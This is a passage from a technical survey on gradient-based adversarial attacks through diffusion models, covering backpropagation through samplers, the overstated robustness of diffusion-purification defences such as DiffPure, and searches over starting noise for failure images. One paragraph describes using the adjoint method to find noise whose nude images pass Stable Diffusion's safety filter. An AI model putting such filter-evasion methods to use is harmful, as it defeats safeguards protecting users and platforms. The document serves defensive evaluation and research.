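Some of this growing and shrinking is correct, as a case with an exact solution shows. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, solved the deterministic sampler for Gaussian data. Suppose the data have mean 0 and standard deviation s in some direction, and noise enters along the straight path of a flow model, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε. At level t the noisy data have standard deviation

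m_t = √((1 − t)² s² + t²).

The exact sampler keeps x_t/m_t constant, so a value that starts one standard deviation from the centre also ends one standard deviation from it. Since m_1 = 1 and m_0 = s, the sampler turns starting noise x_T into s·x_T. (In models where α_T is small but not zero, this is only approximately true.)

Now suppose the data has two directions. Moving along the first, where s = 1, might shift the light from one side of a photograph to the other. Moving along the second, where s = 0.1, adds a fine checkerboard that real photographs hardly ever contain. If the judge is equally sensitive to both, so that its gradient at the image is (1, 1), then the gradient with respect to the starting noise is (1, 0.1).

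When the attacker takes a small step along this gradient, the sampler shrinks the second direction, the checkerboard, again, so the image changes in proportion to (1, 0.01). A direct attack on the pixels would change it in proportion to (1, 1). Going through the noise therefore suppresses the checkerboard a hundredfold, even though the attack does not optimize for a natural-looking result.

*D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, a step along the noise gradient changes the image in the direction A Aᵀ ∇_{x_0} J, where A is the Jacobian of the whole run. For Gaussian data, A Aᵀ is the data's covariance matrix, which has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal in the example above. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be similar, so photographs vary a lot along broad, smooth patterns and very little along pixel-sized noise. This is why changes to the starting noise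 tend to alter lighting, shape or layout rather than add static.

Real images aren't Gaussian, but Ben-Hamu and colleagues proved a similar result for any data if the network is perfectly trained. The derivative of the clean estimate x̂_0 with respect to x_t is α_t/σ_t² times the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_t. Each step therefore favours the directions in which those images vary most. In one test, they optimised the starting noise of a model generating bulbuls, a family of songbirds, until the output matched 90% of the pixels in a target photograph. The images produced during the optimisation stayed realistic and showed several kinds of bulbul.

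*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) used gradients through the whole of Stable Diffusion to find realistic pictures on which two classifiers disagree. The method changed both the starting noise and the vectors that encode the prompt. A classifier based on CLIP labelled stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". The researchers then found real photographs that caused the same mistakes. Searching only for invisible pixel noise would not have pointed to errors of this kind.

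The same formula explains why gradients should grow along some directions. A change in overall brightness moves all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image together. If average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.25, then s along this direction is 0.25 × √3072, or about 14, and the gradient should grow about fourteenfold. A change made partway through sampling is multiplied by s/m_t, which for brightness falls from about 14 at the start to 1 at the end. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) likewise reports that perturbations tend to affect the image more if they come early and lie along directions in which the data vary.

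However, the filtering has limits. Image classifiers can be extremely sensitive to faint patterns, and if the judge were 100 times more sensitive to the checkerboard than to the lighting, a step along the noise gradient would change both equally. When Ben-Hamu and colleagues optimised the starting noise of a molecule generator to obtain chosen chemical properties, the share of stable molecules fell from 72% to 59%. The Gaussian formula also describes the early steps better than the late ones. Wang and Vastola replaced the first 15–30% of sampling steps with it while keeping image quality high, but at low noise levels trained networks follow more complicated structure.

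### Exact gradients with less memory

The simplest way to reduce memory use is gradient checkpointing. During the forward pass, the computer saves each state x_k and discards the activations. During the backward pass, it reruns the network on one saved state at a time, uses the recomputed activations to multiply the gradient by that step's Jacobian, and then discards them. Fifty latents of 16,384 numbers take only about 3 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so peak memory is close to what a single network call needs. Checkpointing requires one extra forward call per step. The gradient is exact apart from rounding, whichever sampler the attacker uses.

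When Novack and colleagues used checkpointing on their music model, going from 20 to 50 steps raised memory only from 5.0 to 5.1 gigabytes, but raised the time for each update from 1.9 to 4.5 seconds. Checkpointing therefore solves the memory problem, but the time still grows in proportion to the number of steps. It also doesn't prevent gradients from exploding or vanishing, because it computes the same product of Jacobians.

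Wallace and colleagues took another route with a method they call DOODL, short for Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents. It uses an invertible sampler, EDICT, which can reconstruct earlier states from later ones and so doesn't have to save them. EDICT runs two copies of the state, x and y, side by side. Leaving out a final mixing of the two copies, each step computes

x′ = a x + b ε_θ(y), then y′ = a y + b ε_θ(x′),

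where a and b are known numbers for that step. To go backwards, the computer uses x′ to work out ε_θ(x′), subtracts it from y′ to recover y, and then uses y to recover x in the same way. Ordinary DDIM can't do this exactly, because its noise prediction depends on the very state that the computer is trying to recover.

The mixing keeps the two copies from drifting apart, but stronger mixing makes rounding errors worse during inversion. Wallace and colleagues also average the copies after each update, rescale the noise to its original length, limit the size of the gradient and add a little fresh noise. DOODL computes its gradient through the EDICT sampler, so an attacker targeting a model that runs on DDIM still has to check the result on DDIM.

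Wallace and colleagues had rejected checkpointing because, with memory held constant, it would multiply the work of the backward pass by the number of steps. That is true if the computer saves no intermediate states, but saving them takes almost no memory. Novack and colleagues report that DOODL's published code uses ordinary checkpointing and never performs the inversion. By their count, checkpointed DDIM needs twice as many network calls as plain backpropagation, DOODL's code four times as many, and true inversion six times as many. In their test with 20 steps, DOODL took 4.2 seconds per update and used 8.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.9 seconds and 5.0 gigabytes for checkpointed DDIM. The two methods needed about the same number of updates to converge, so checkpointing is the better choice for most attackers.

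### The adjoint method

Pan, Liew and colleagues (2023), in *AdjointDPM*, treat sampling as a continuous process, dx/dt = u(x, t), where u is the velocity that the network supplies. Let a(t) be the gradient of J with respect to the state at level t. It follows an equation of its own,

da/dt = −(∂u/∂x)ᵀ a,

which is the chain rule for infinitely small steps. The method starts at the finished image, where a is the judge's gradient, and solves the equations for x and a together back to the starting noise. It needs no stored path, so memory stays constant however many steps the solver takes.

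A solver that retraces the path introduces numerical error, because its finite steps don't land exactly where the forward run went. Suppose a crude forward step shrinks a number by 10% and the matching backward step grows it by 10%. The pair leaves the number 1% too small, and fifty such pairs would leave it almost 40% too small. Better solvers have much smaller errors, but they still only approximate the gradient of the sampler that made the image.

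Pan and colleagues reduce the error by solving the linear part of the equation exactly. With y = x/α_t and ρ = σ_t/α_t, the sampling equation becomes dy/dρ = ε_θ, so only the network's term needs numerical approximation. On CIFAR-10, this change improved the Fréchet inception distance from 9.50 to 4.36 with 10 network calls and from 5.64 to 2.58 with 50. These figures measure image quality, not gradient accuracy.

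They then used the method to attack Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Searching near an ordinary starting noise, they found others whose images still contained nudity but passed the filter. They also used it to make a classifier mislabel about 51% of the images generated by a smaller model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Fewer steps and one-step estimates

An attacker can also shorten the chain of denoising steps. Ben-Hamu and colleagues mostly used six network calls and checkpointing. Each search ran the sampler many times, so it still took 5 to 15 minutes per image on an older graphics card, and 30 to 40 minutes with large text-to-image models.

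The gradient of a short run is exact for that run, but the short run is a different function from the long one. The Gaussian example shows how different. For equal steps along the straight path, a step from t to r multiplies the state by

[(1 − t)(1 − r) s² + t r]/m_t²,

and the product over all steps gives both the sampler's output per unit of noise and the size of the gradient.

| Number of steps | Direction with s = 1 | Direction with s = 0.1 |
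|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.091 |
| Exact sampler | 1 | 0.1 |

With one step, the gradient is zero because the sampler outputs the average image whatever the noise. With two or five steps, the sampler suppresses the second direction much more than it should, so an attack would mostly find failures in broad features. Song and colleagues found that DDIM images keep their high-level features when the number of steps changes, which suggests that many of these failures would survive in a longer run. The attacker can check by regenerating the image with the usual number of steps.

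The one-step clean estimate x̂_0 needs even less computation. The attacker stops at some state x_t, computes x̂_0 with one network call, and differentiates the judge's rating of it. In the Gaussian example, the estimate changes by (1 − t) s²/m_t² for each unit of change in x_t. Halfway through sampling, at t = 0.5, this is 1 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second, while the true values for the rest of the run are 1.41 and 0.20. Near the end, at t = 0.1, it is 1.10 and 0.50, compared with true values of 1.10 and 0.74. At pure noise, t = 1, it is zero, so the estimate is useless there. It is biased towards broad features in the middle of sampling and fairly good near the end.

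Wallace and colleagues illustrated the problem with the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", for which a one-step estimate at high noise looks little like the finished picture. They also used both kinds of gradient to make Stable Diffusion generate particular bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types. Compared with unguided images, one-step guidance worsened the average distance from real photographs by 6.1% for birds, 0.3% for dogs and 13.7% for aircraft. DOODL improved it by 3.2%, 5.3% and 0.4%. Gradient quality doesn't account for all of this difference, because DOODL generates the whole image repeatedly and corrects it each time, while guidance makes a single pass.

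### A shortcut from Picard iteration

*You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the whole sampler but differentiating through only one of its network calls, a method called Shortcut Diffusion Optimization (SDO). Liu and colleagues had already used a residual connection to carry gradients past the denoising steps in their search for bad starting noise.

SDO's derivation starts from a way of computing all the sampling steps in parallel. Write each of N equal steps as x_{k−1} = x_k − (1/N) u(x_k). Adding up the steps expresses every state in terms of the starting noise and the states before it, and for the finished image this gives

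x_0 = x_N − (1/N) [u(x_N) + u(x_{N−1}) + ⋯ + u(x_1)].

Picard iteration starts with a guess for the whole path, substitutes it into the right-hand sides of these equations to get a better path, and repeats until the path stops changing. The result is the same path that ordinary step-by-step sampling would have produced.

Let X stand for all the states after x_N, and write one round of the iteration as Φ, so that the finished path satisfies X = Φ(X, x_N). Differentiating both sides with respect to x_N and solving for the derivative of X gives

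dX/dx_N = (I − K)⁻¹ ∂Φ/∂x_N = (I + K + K² + ⋯) ∂Φ/∂x_N, with K = ∂Φ/∂X.

This is still exact. SDO keeps only the I and drops every term that contains K, which amounts to ignoring the effect of the starting noise on later velocities through the states in between. In the equation for x_0, only x_N and u(x_N) then depend on the starting noise, and their derivative is the Jacobian of the first sampling step. The approximate gradient is

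∇̂_{x_N} J = A_Nᵀ ∇_{x_0} J.

The attacker treats every Jacobian in the product except the first as the identity matrix. In code, this means switching off gradient tracking for every network call after the first. With the DDIM rule, the later steps still multiply the gradient by their α_s/α_t factors, which changes its size but not its direction.

Dou and colleagues prove a bound on the error. It assumes that Φ is a contraction, meaning that one round of the iteration brings any two paths closer together by at least a factor λ < 1. If the judge's gradient is never longer than ρ, then

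‖∇J − ∇̂J‖ ≤ λ² ρ/(1 − λ).

The error is at most about 1% of ρ when λ = 0.1, but it can reach half of ρ when λ = 0.5 and eight times ρ when λ = 0.9.

The contraction assumption fails for the iteration as Dou and colleagues write it, because the path includes the starting noise x_N, which each round copies unchanged. Two paths with different starting noise therefore never get closer in that entry. Holding x_N fixed, as in the derivation above, avoids this problem, but their proof gets one of its two factors of λ by treating the dependence on x_N as part of the contraction. Without that step, a factor of about 7 replaces that λ in the Gaussian example with 50 steps, and the bound becomes much weaker.

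Dou and colleagues infer that λ is small from experiments in which Picard iteration converged after a few rounds. This is weak evidence, because each round makes at least one more state exactly right, so the iteration must finish within N rounds whether or not it is a contraction. In the Gaussian example with 50 steps and x_N held fixed, the largest factor by which K can stretch a difference between two paths is below 1 in the direction with s = 1 but about 1.2 in the direction with s = 0.1, so the assumption fails in the direction where the true gradient should shrink most.

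In this example, x_N is pure noise and contains no information about the clean image, so the network's estimate of that image doesn't depend on x_N. The first step therefore multiplies the noise by 1 − 1/N, which makes the shortcut's factor 0.98 in both directions with 50 steps. The exact sampler's factors are 1 and 0.1, so the shortcut is almost right in the first direction and about ten times too large in the second.

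If the judge's gradient is (1, 1), the true noise gradient points along (1, 0.1) and the shortcut points along (1, 1), 39 degrees away. A step along the shortcut still raises the judge's rating by about 77% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. The sampler then shrinks the second component, the checkerboard, by a factor of ten, so the image changes in proportion to (1, 0.1). The true gradient would suppress the checkerboard a hundredfold, and a direct attack on the pixels wouldn't suppress it at all.

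Whether or not the data is Gaussian, SDO with an ideal network that starts from pure noise copies the judge's gradient from the image to the noise and rescales it. This gradient contains no information about what real images look like, so only the forward run of the sampler keeps the result natural. Trained networks deviate from this ideal, especially with strong guidance, so their first Jacobian may contain useful information. A trained network's full map can also shift and distort patterns, in which case SDO's gradient might not even point in a direction that increases the judge's output.

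### Savings and results on adversarial images

Dou and colleagues compared SDO with AdjointDPM and DOODL on a single A100 graphics card. They timed the computation of one gradient with respect to the starting noise, for one pixel-based model and one latent-based model. In a separate test, they tried to make ResNet50, a standard image classifier, mislabel generated images.

| | SDO | AdjointDPM | DOODL |
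|---|---|---|---|
| Time per gradient, pixel model | 1.6 s | 18.7 s | 30.0 s |
| Time per gradient, latent model | 1.9 s | 17.1 s | 27.2 s |
| Memory, pixel model | 6.1 GB | 9.4 GB | 11.3 GB |
| Memory, latent model | 10.3 GB | 15.9 GB | 18.6 GB |
| Images the classifier mislabelled | 96.3% | 52.5% | 51.6% |
| LPIPS from the original image | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Fréchet inception distance | 58.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 |

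SDO took about 90% less time than AdjointDPM and about 35% less memory. The table omits checkpointed DDIM, the natural comparison. If a backward pass through the network takes as long as two forward passes, as is typical, a checkpointed gradient over 50 steps takes about as long as 200 forward passes. SDO needs about 52, most of them to generate the image. By this rough count, SDO would save about three quarters of the time, which is a lot for a search that needs hundreds of gradients.

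In the classifier test, Dou and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 13 ImageNet classes and removed those that ResNet50 already misclassified, leaving 1,179. They took 30 gradient steps on each starting noise with a learning rate of 0.1, keeping every noise value within 0.1 of its original. SDO fooled the classifier almost twice as often as the other methods and changed the images less.

Dou and colleagues think the cruder gradient does better because the shortcut avoids exploding gradients. They show that gradients grow sharply as backpropagation goes through more steps. But they measured this for the network's weights during fine-tuning, and the gradient for the starting noise may behave differently.

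The Gaussian example suggests another explanation. The easiest way to fool a classifier without visibly changing the picture is to add faint, fine-grained patterns, which the true gradient suppresses and the shortcut mostly lets through. The limit of 0.1 on each number also helps the shortcut. In the example, both gradients push each number towards the same edge of the allowed range, but with a fixed learning rate the true gradient moves ten times more slowly in the second direction and may not reach the edge in 30 steps. If this explanation is right, SDO does better because changes that look like pixel noise suit the attack's goal, which is consistent with the very low LPIPS.

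SDO also did better than DOODL and AdjointDPM on goals that require visible changes. Its images reached a predicted beauty score of 9.13 out of 10, compared with 9.02 for DOODL and 8.96 for AdjointDPM. When the goal was to match the style of a reference picture, its style error was 268, compared with 357 for DOODL and 397 for AdjointDPM, but its images matched their prompts slightly less well than those of the other two. Both tests used the same score to optimise the images and to evaluate them, so some of the gain may come from exploiting flaws in the scoring model.

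These results make SDO a reasonable choice for a quick first search, but they don't show that its gradient is accurate or that it is equally good at finding images with the wrong content. A direct test of the approximation would compute SDO's gradient and a checkpointed gradient for the same starting noise on a trained model, then measure the angle between them.

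## How wrong gradients made diffusion-based defences look strong

A diffusion model can act as a filter in front of an image classifier. In this defence, called purification, the model adds noise to each picture and then removes it, in the hope that any adversarial perturbation disappears too. A white-box attacker has to differentiate through the whole denoising run to fool the classifier behind it, so purification has become the best-documented test of the gradient methods described above. The measured accuracy of one such defence under attack fell from about 71% to below 20% within a few years, although the defence stayed the same. Part of the fall came from better gradients and much of the rest from a stricter definition of success.

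### DiffPure and its first score

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the DiffPure defence in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds a fairly low level of noise to a possibly attacked image x, giving x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, then uses a random sampler to recover a clean image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining. On CIFAR-10 the noise level is a tenth of the way up the scale, where α_t is about 0.95 and σ_t about 0.32. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as the noise grows, but too much noise also erases what the picture shows.

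The perturbation survives this noise, so the denoiser has to remove it, even though the noise is about five times larger at each pixel. The usual limit on a CIFAR-10 perturbation is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.06 when pixel values run from −1 to 1. The perturbation's changes to individual pixels add up along one direction, while the noise is random and mostly cancels out along it. A perturbation that uses the full limit on all 3,072 values has a length of about 3.3 after scaling, while the noise typically contributes only about 0.3 along that direction.

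Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and computed gradients with the adjoint method. The robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right, was 70.64%. The best comparable classifier trained on adversarial examples, without extra data, reached 65.24%.

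In the same paper, switching to a deterministic sampler raised accuracy on unattacked images slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy dropped to 39.86%. The researchers thought the deterministic version was easier to attack because it had less randomness. If so, much of DiffPure's strength came from its random draws rather than from cleaning the image.

### Averaging gradients over random draws

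Randomness is a problem for an attacker because a gradient computed with one set of noise draws may be useless for another. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let ξ stand for all the noise drawn in one purification, P(x, ξ) for the purified image and C for the classifier. The attacker draws K sets of noise and averages:

g = (1/K) Σ_k ∇_x 𝓛(C(P(x, ξ_k)), y).

As K grows, g approaches the gradient of the average loss, and PGD can use it like any other gradient.

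EOT can fail in two ways. With few draws, the average is noisy. Even with a perfect average, the attack targets the defence's average behaviour, while the defender classifies each picture after a single purification with new noise. If different draws are vulnerable to different perturbations, one that does moderate harm on average may not fool any particular draw.

A defence masks its gradients when it makes them uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Such a defence looks strong until someone uses a better method to search for those examples.

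### From 71% to 46%

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method's numerical errors were weakening the attack. They replaced that method with a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that they could backpropagate through it directly. They also compared AutoAttack with PGD plus EOT (200 updates and 20 draws). Their tests and the original result together give DiffPure's robust accuracy for each combination of gradient method and attack.

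| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Neither change has much effect alone. Better gradients lower the AutoAttack result by 7 points, and switching to PGD with the old gradients slightly weakens the attack. Together, the two changes lower measured robustness by 24 points. An evaluator who tried only one of them could reasonably have concluded that DiffPure was about as robust as first reported.

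The surrogate gradient is still an approximation because it is computed through a shorter denoising run than the defender's. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) computed full gradients by checkpointing, again with 200 updates, 20 draws and 512 images, and got 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the updates gave 46.16%, so increasing either one doesn't make the attack meaningfully stronger. The paper compares its result with an original score of 71.29%, which is for a larger classifier than the 70.64% score. The settings may therefore not match exactly, but the two original scores are close enough that this hardly matters.

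Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, reached 46.88% by another route. They worried that a gradient from the classifier would vanish or explode on its way back through hundreds of denoising steps, so they added a loss at intermediate steps:

𝓛_total = 𝓛_class + λ E_t [ a(t) d(x_t, x′_t) ].

Here x_t is the image at level t as noise is added, x′_t is the image at the same level as noise is removed, d is a distance, and λ and a(t) are weights. Raising the second term pushes the denoised images away from the path they should retrace. The attack worked better with this loss spread evenly over the steps than concentrated at either end. It saved memory by backpropagating through one segment of the run at a time, which is a form of checkpointing.

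Kang and colleagues credit the extra loss with much of the improvement, but Li and colleagues got practically the same result without it. Every robust accuracy that the *DiffAttack* paper reports for its own attack on DiffPure is also a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a test on only 64 images, with a standard error of about 6 points.

### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

The lowest of the well-known figures, 16.8%, comes from a different kind of test. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise that the defender would use. This makes purification deterministic, so the attacker doesn't need EOT.

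| What the attacker knows besides the weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise drawn during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

The figures 70.64%, 46% and 16.8% are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used a smaller diffusion model than DiffPure's and a shorter attack, with 20 updates and 10 draws. DiffPure's own model scored 55.96% under that attack. The fair comparison for the 16.8% is the 47.27% in the same table, which puts the effect of hiding the noise from the attacker at about 30 points. That estimate is probably too high, because a longer attack without knowledge of the noise lowered the 47.27% to 41.02%.

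An attacker would know the noise only if the defender reused or leaked a seed. Liu and colleagues think that hiding the noise gives real protection. They built perturbations against 128 known sets of noise at once, and these raised the classifier's loss much less than perturbations built against a single known set. They infer that no single direction works for all sets of noise. However, each perturbation came from a single gradient step, and a longer search might find a direction that works for most sets.

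### Compression and masking

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) splits measured robustness into the part that remains when attacker and defender use the same noise and the part that comes from the attacker not knowing the noise. On CIFAR-10, the purified classifier's accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% when the noise was fixed and known to the attacker. On ImageNet, with a cruder gradient, the corresponding figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%.

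They call the remainder gradient masking and conclude that it makes up most of the reported robustness. But its size depends on the attack: it is 48 points against plain PGD and 36 against EOT, and would shrink with an attack as strong as the one that brought DiffPure to 46%.

To explain the remainder, Liu and Wei compared the perturbations that the attack finds for different noise draws. Perturbations for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for the defender's draw to 0.17. More draws would help only up to a limit. If the best perturbations for any two draws have a cosine of 0.082, the average over infinitely many draws would have a cosine of √0.082, or about 0.29, with the best perturbation for a new draw. They therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares a perturbation on one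 system and uses it on another.

The robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise has a different explanation. Purification moves an attacked image further from the original. In the tests, the average distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement depends on the noise and hardly at all on the perturbation. With the noise fixed, purification moves an image and all its slightly perturbed neighbours to roughly the same new place and squeezes them together, shrinking a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 to 0.24. The classifier usually recognises the picture in its new place, and the attacker has only about a quarter as much room to move it.

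Liu and Wei measure this squeezing with a compression rate,

CR = ‖P(x + η, ξ) − P(x, ξ)‖ / ‖η‖,

averaged over small random perturbations η. They also measured how large a perturbation the bare classifier tolerates around each purified image. From these two quantities they could predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier at all.

| Purifier, with known noise | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
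|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (DDIM) denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random denoising without the initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

In this range, a little more compression adds a lot of robustness. The compression has the same cause as the suppressed checkerboard in the Gaussian example, so it hardly affects changes to things that vary between photographs, and purification offers little protection against those changes.

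### Counting more than one purification

DiffPure classifies each image after one random purification, and most studies judged attacks by purifying the final image just once, so a lucky draw counted as a successful defence. *DiffHammer*, a 2024 attack, instead purifies the image ten times at each step of the attack and counts a success if any of the ten results is misclassified, according to *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). The justification is that an attacker can often submit the same picture again, for example at a login check. If a perturbation fools the classifier on only 5% of draws, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 40% of the time.

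Kassis and colleagues adopted this rule and also went through the code that earlier studies had used for their gradients. They found several errors.

- **Mismatched times.** A common software library rounds the time of each denoising step slightly differently from the checkpointing code. The backward pass then calls the network at slightly wrong noise levels, and the differences build up. Over the 100 steps that DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10, the error was as large as the gradient itself.
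- **Mismatched steps.** The code for *DiffHammer* ran the defence with small steps but computed gradients as if it had taken larger ones. The resulting error was again about as large as the correct gradient.
- **Missing paths.** Some purifiers use the input image to guide denoising, and the guidance is itself a gradient. Differentiating it needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't track unless told to, so earlier attacks ignored this route from the input to the output.
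- **Too few draws.** Most studies averaged 10 to 20 draws, while the variance of the gradient kept falling noticeably until about 64.

They repeated the attacks on DiffPure with corrected gradients, using 256 images and the larger classifier. Under "worst of ten", an image counts as safe only if the classifier labels all ten purified copies correctly. "Majority vote" takes the most common label among the ten copies.

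| Attack | Worst of ten, earlier code | Worst of ten, corrected | Majority vote, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard full-gradient attack | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The two specialised attacks have no clear advantage over the standard one in the last column, where the largest difference is three images. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, DiffAttack did worse than the standard attack: accuracy under majority vote was 42.21% against DiffAttack and 32.81% against the standard attack. The extra loss at intermediate steps therefore seems unnecessary when the gradients are correct.

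Correct gradients made less difference to the original score, which was based on a single purification. Kassis and colleagues got 48.05%, within sampling error of the roughly 46% that others had already found. The 14-point drop they report is measured from 62.11%, the score of a version of DiffPure that Liu and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Unmodified DiffPure scored 55.96% in the same study. A rerun of that study's protocol, which purified the final image 20 times and counted the defence as failing if any of the 20 attempts failed, is better evidence. With correct gradients, DiffPure scored 30.86%, about 25 points below the earlier result.

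The worst-of-ten figures also need a control, which is worst-of-ten accuracy on unattacked images. Even without an attack, DiffPure misclassifies about one image in ten after a single purification, and more images will fail at least once in ten tries. The 89.06% accuracy reported alongside these results for unattacked images probably isn't a worst-of-ten score, because it is so close to the usual single-purification figure. Without the control, nobody can tell how much of the fall to 17.19% is due to the perturbation.

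Missing gradient paths produced the most misleading result. MimicDiffusion, a purifier, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so every path from the input to the classifier runs through the guidance, which earlier attacks left out of their gradients. Its published robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% under majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure.

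### Attempts to repair the defence

Majority voting strengthens the defence by preventing an attacker from succeeding with one lucky draw, but it multiplies the computation needed for every classification. Its protection also depends on what the attacker may change. Kassis and colleagues built smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which spread over neighbouring pixels and survive added noise better than fine patterns. These perturbations reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3% even under majority vote. The attack limits perceptual distance (an LPIPS of 0.05) rather than the change to each pixel, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the series that began at 70.64%.

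Other researchers have retrained the diffusion model. DiffPure uses a model that learned only to remove Gaussian noise, and Li and colleagues teach theirs to remove adversarial perturbations as well. Their method, ADBM, starts from an existing model and adds a perturbation ε_a to the training images. The network then has to predict

ε + c_t ε_a

instead of ε alone. At the noise level where purification starts, c_t equals α_t/σ_t, which is about 3 on CIFAR-10. With this value, subtracting the predicted noise removes the perturbation exactly. The weight shrinks to zero as the image gets cleaner. ADBM improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure, with similar accuracy on unattacked images.

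In a related method, Liu and colleagues search for perturbations that fool a classifier after one-step denoising, then replace each perturbation's values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order, so that it still resembles the noise the model was built for. Training on these perturbations raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under their strongest attack. It also improved accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise, so the gain doesn't come only from making gradients harder to find. On ImageNet, the same training raised robust accuracy only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

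These gains are small compared with the measurement errors described above. A defence that is 5 points better under one team's attack could easily lose that lead under another's. A fair comparison would test the old and new defences against the same corrected attack, with the same number of purifications.

### What to check before trusting a result

Anyone who reports an attack through a diffusion model, whether on a classifier or on the generator itself, can test the gradient directly. Fix all the noise, choose a random direction v and a small step h, and compare

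[J(x + h v) − J(x − h v)]/(2h) with v · ∇J(x).

The two numbers should nearly agree. The test takes two extra forward runs per direction and would expose a missing path or a mismatched step size. It should use the full number of denoising steps, because the timing error in the DiffPure code grew from small in short runs to severe in long ones. Kassis and colleagues add a stricter check for checkpointing, requiring every state recomputed on the backward pass to equal the one saved on the forward pass.

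Evaluators should also make the attack strong enough by increasing the updates and random draws until accuracy stops falling, as Li and colleagues did. This takes a lot of computation. With 200 updates, 20 draws and 100 denoising steps, a single image needs 400,000 forward calls to the network, not counting backward passes. Liu and colleagues needed about a week on eight graphics cards for 1,024 ImageNet images. Accuracy can also level off when the attack uses a wrong gradient, so a plateau doesn't prove that the gradient is right.

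Rerunning the attack with noise known to the attacker shows how much of the remaining robustness depends on keeping the noise secret. Results for one purification, for the worst of several and for a majority vote measure different things, and each needs its own score on unattacked images. A new loss or search method should be compared with a plain attack that uses the same gradient code, because its apparent advantage may otherwise come only from fixing a bug in that code.

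An attack on a generator's starting noise needs a similar check if the sampler is random. An attacker who optimises against recorded random draws is in the same position as one who knows DiffPure's noise. The bad image may disappear when the draws change, so the evaluator should keep the attacked starting noise, generate the image again with fresh draws and report how often the result is still bad.

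## Attacks on the starting noise

An attacker can keep a generator's prompt and weights fixed and search for starting noise z_T that makes it fail on a prompt as simple as "a photo of a cat". Researchers improve images with almost the same search, but for noise whose images a judge scores highly, so methods and results carry over between the two uses. The hard part is keeping the noise typical, since a failure from noise that ordinary sampling would never produce is weak evidence about the images people get.

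### The attack loop

The attacker starts from a random z_T and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises J, the judge's score for a bad image. Finding that direction through a many-step sampler requires checkpointing or an approximation, such as the shortcut Dou and colleagues propose. Ordinary backpropagation is enough for a model that generates an image in one step.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, give a complete loop for one-step models. They use it to improve images, and an attacker would put J in place of their reward. Each update is

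g = clip(∇_z [J(z) + 0.01 K(z)]), v ← 0.9 v + 5 g, z ← z + v.

Here K is a regulariser that favours noise of typical length, clip limits the gradient's length to at most 0.1, and v is the momentum from earlier updates. After 50 updates, the loop returns the best-scoring image from the whole run.

Clipping limits the first step to a length of at most 0.5, while the noise has a length of about 128. But if the gradients kept pointing the same way, momentum would make the steps almost ten times longer, and 50 of them could move the noise about 200 units, which is more than the 181 units between two unrelated draws. In practice, Eyring and colleagues found that the final images still shared many details with the first ones. They stop early, and an attacker has reason to do the same, because the noise with the highest possible score is likely to be an adversarial example for the reward model.

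### How SAGE searches for failures

Liu and colleagues present SAGE, their 2023 method, as the first successful attack on the starting noise of text-to-image diffusion models. (The name stands for Searching Adversarial Failures in Text-guided Generative Models.) They used the prompt "A photo of a" followed by one of 20 common objects, such as a cat, a train or a laptop. The search starts from an ordinary z_T and adds a perturbation d, which is zero at first and changes by

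d ← clip[ d + 0.05 r · sign(∇_d J) ],

where clip now keeps every entry between −1 and 1, and r is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each update. The search runs for at most 500 updates. So far this is projected gradient descent with a random step size.

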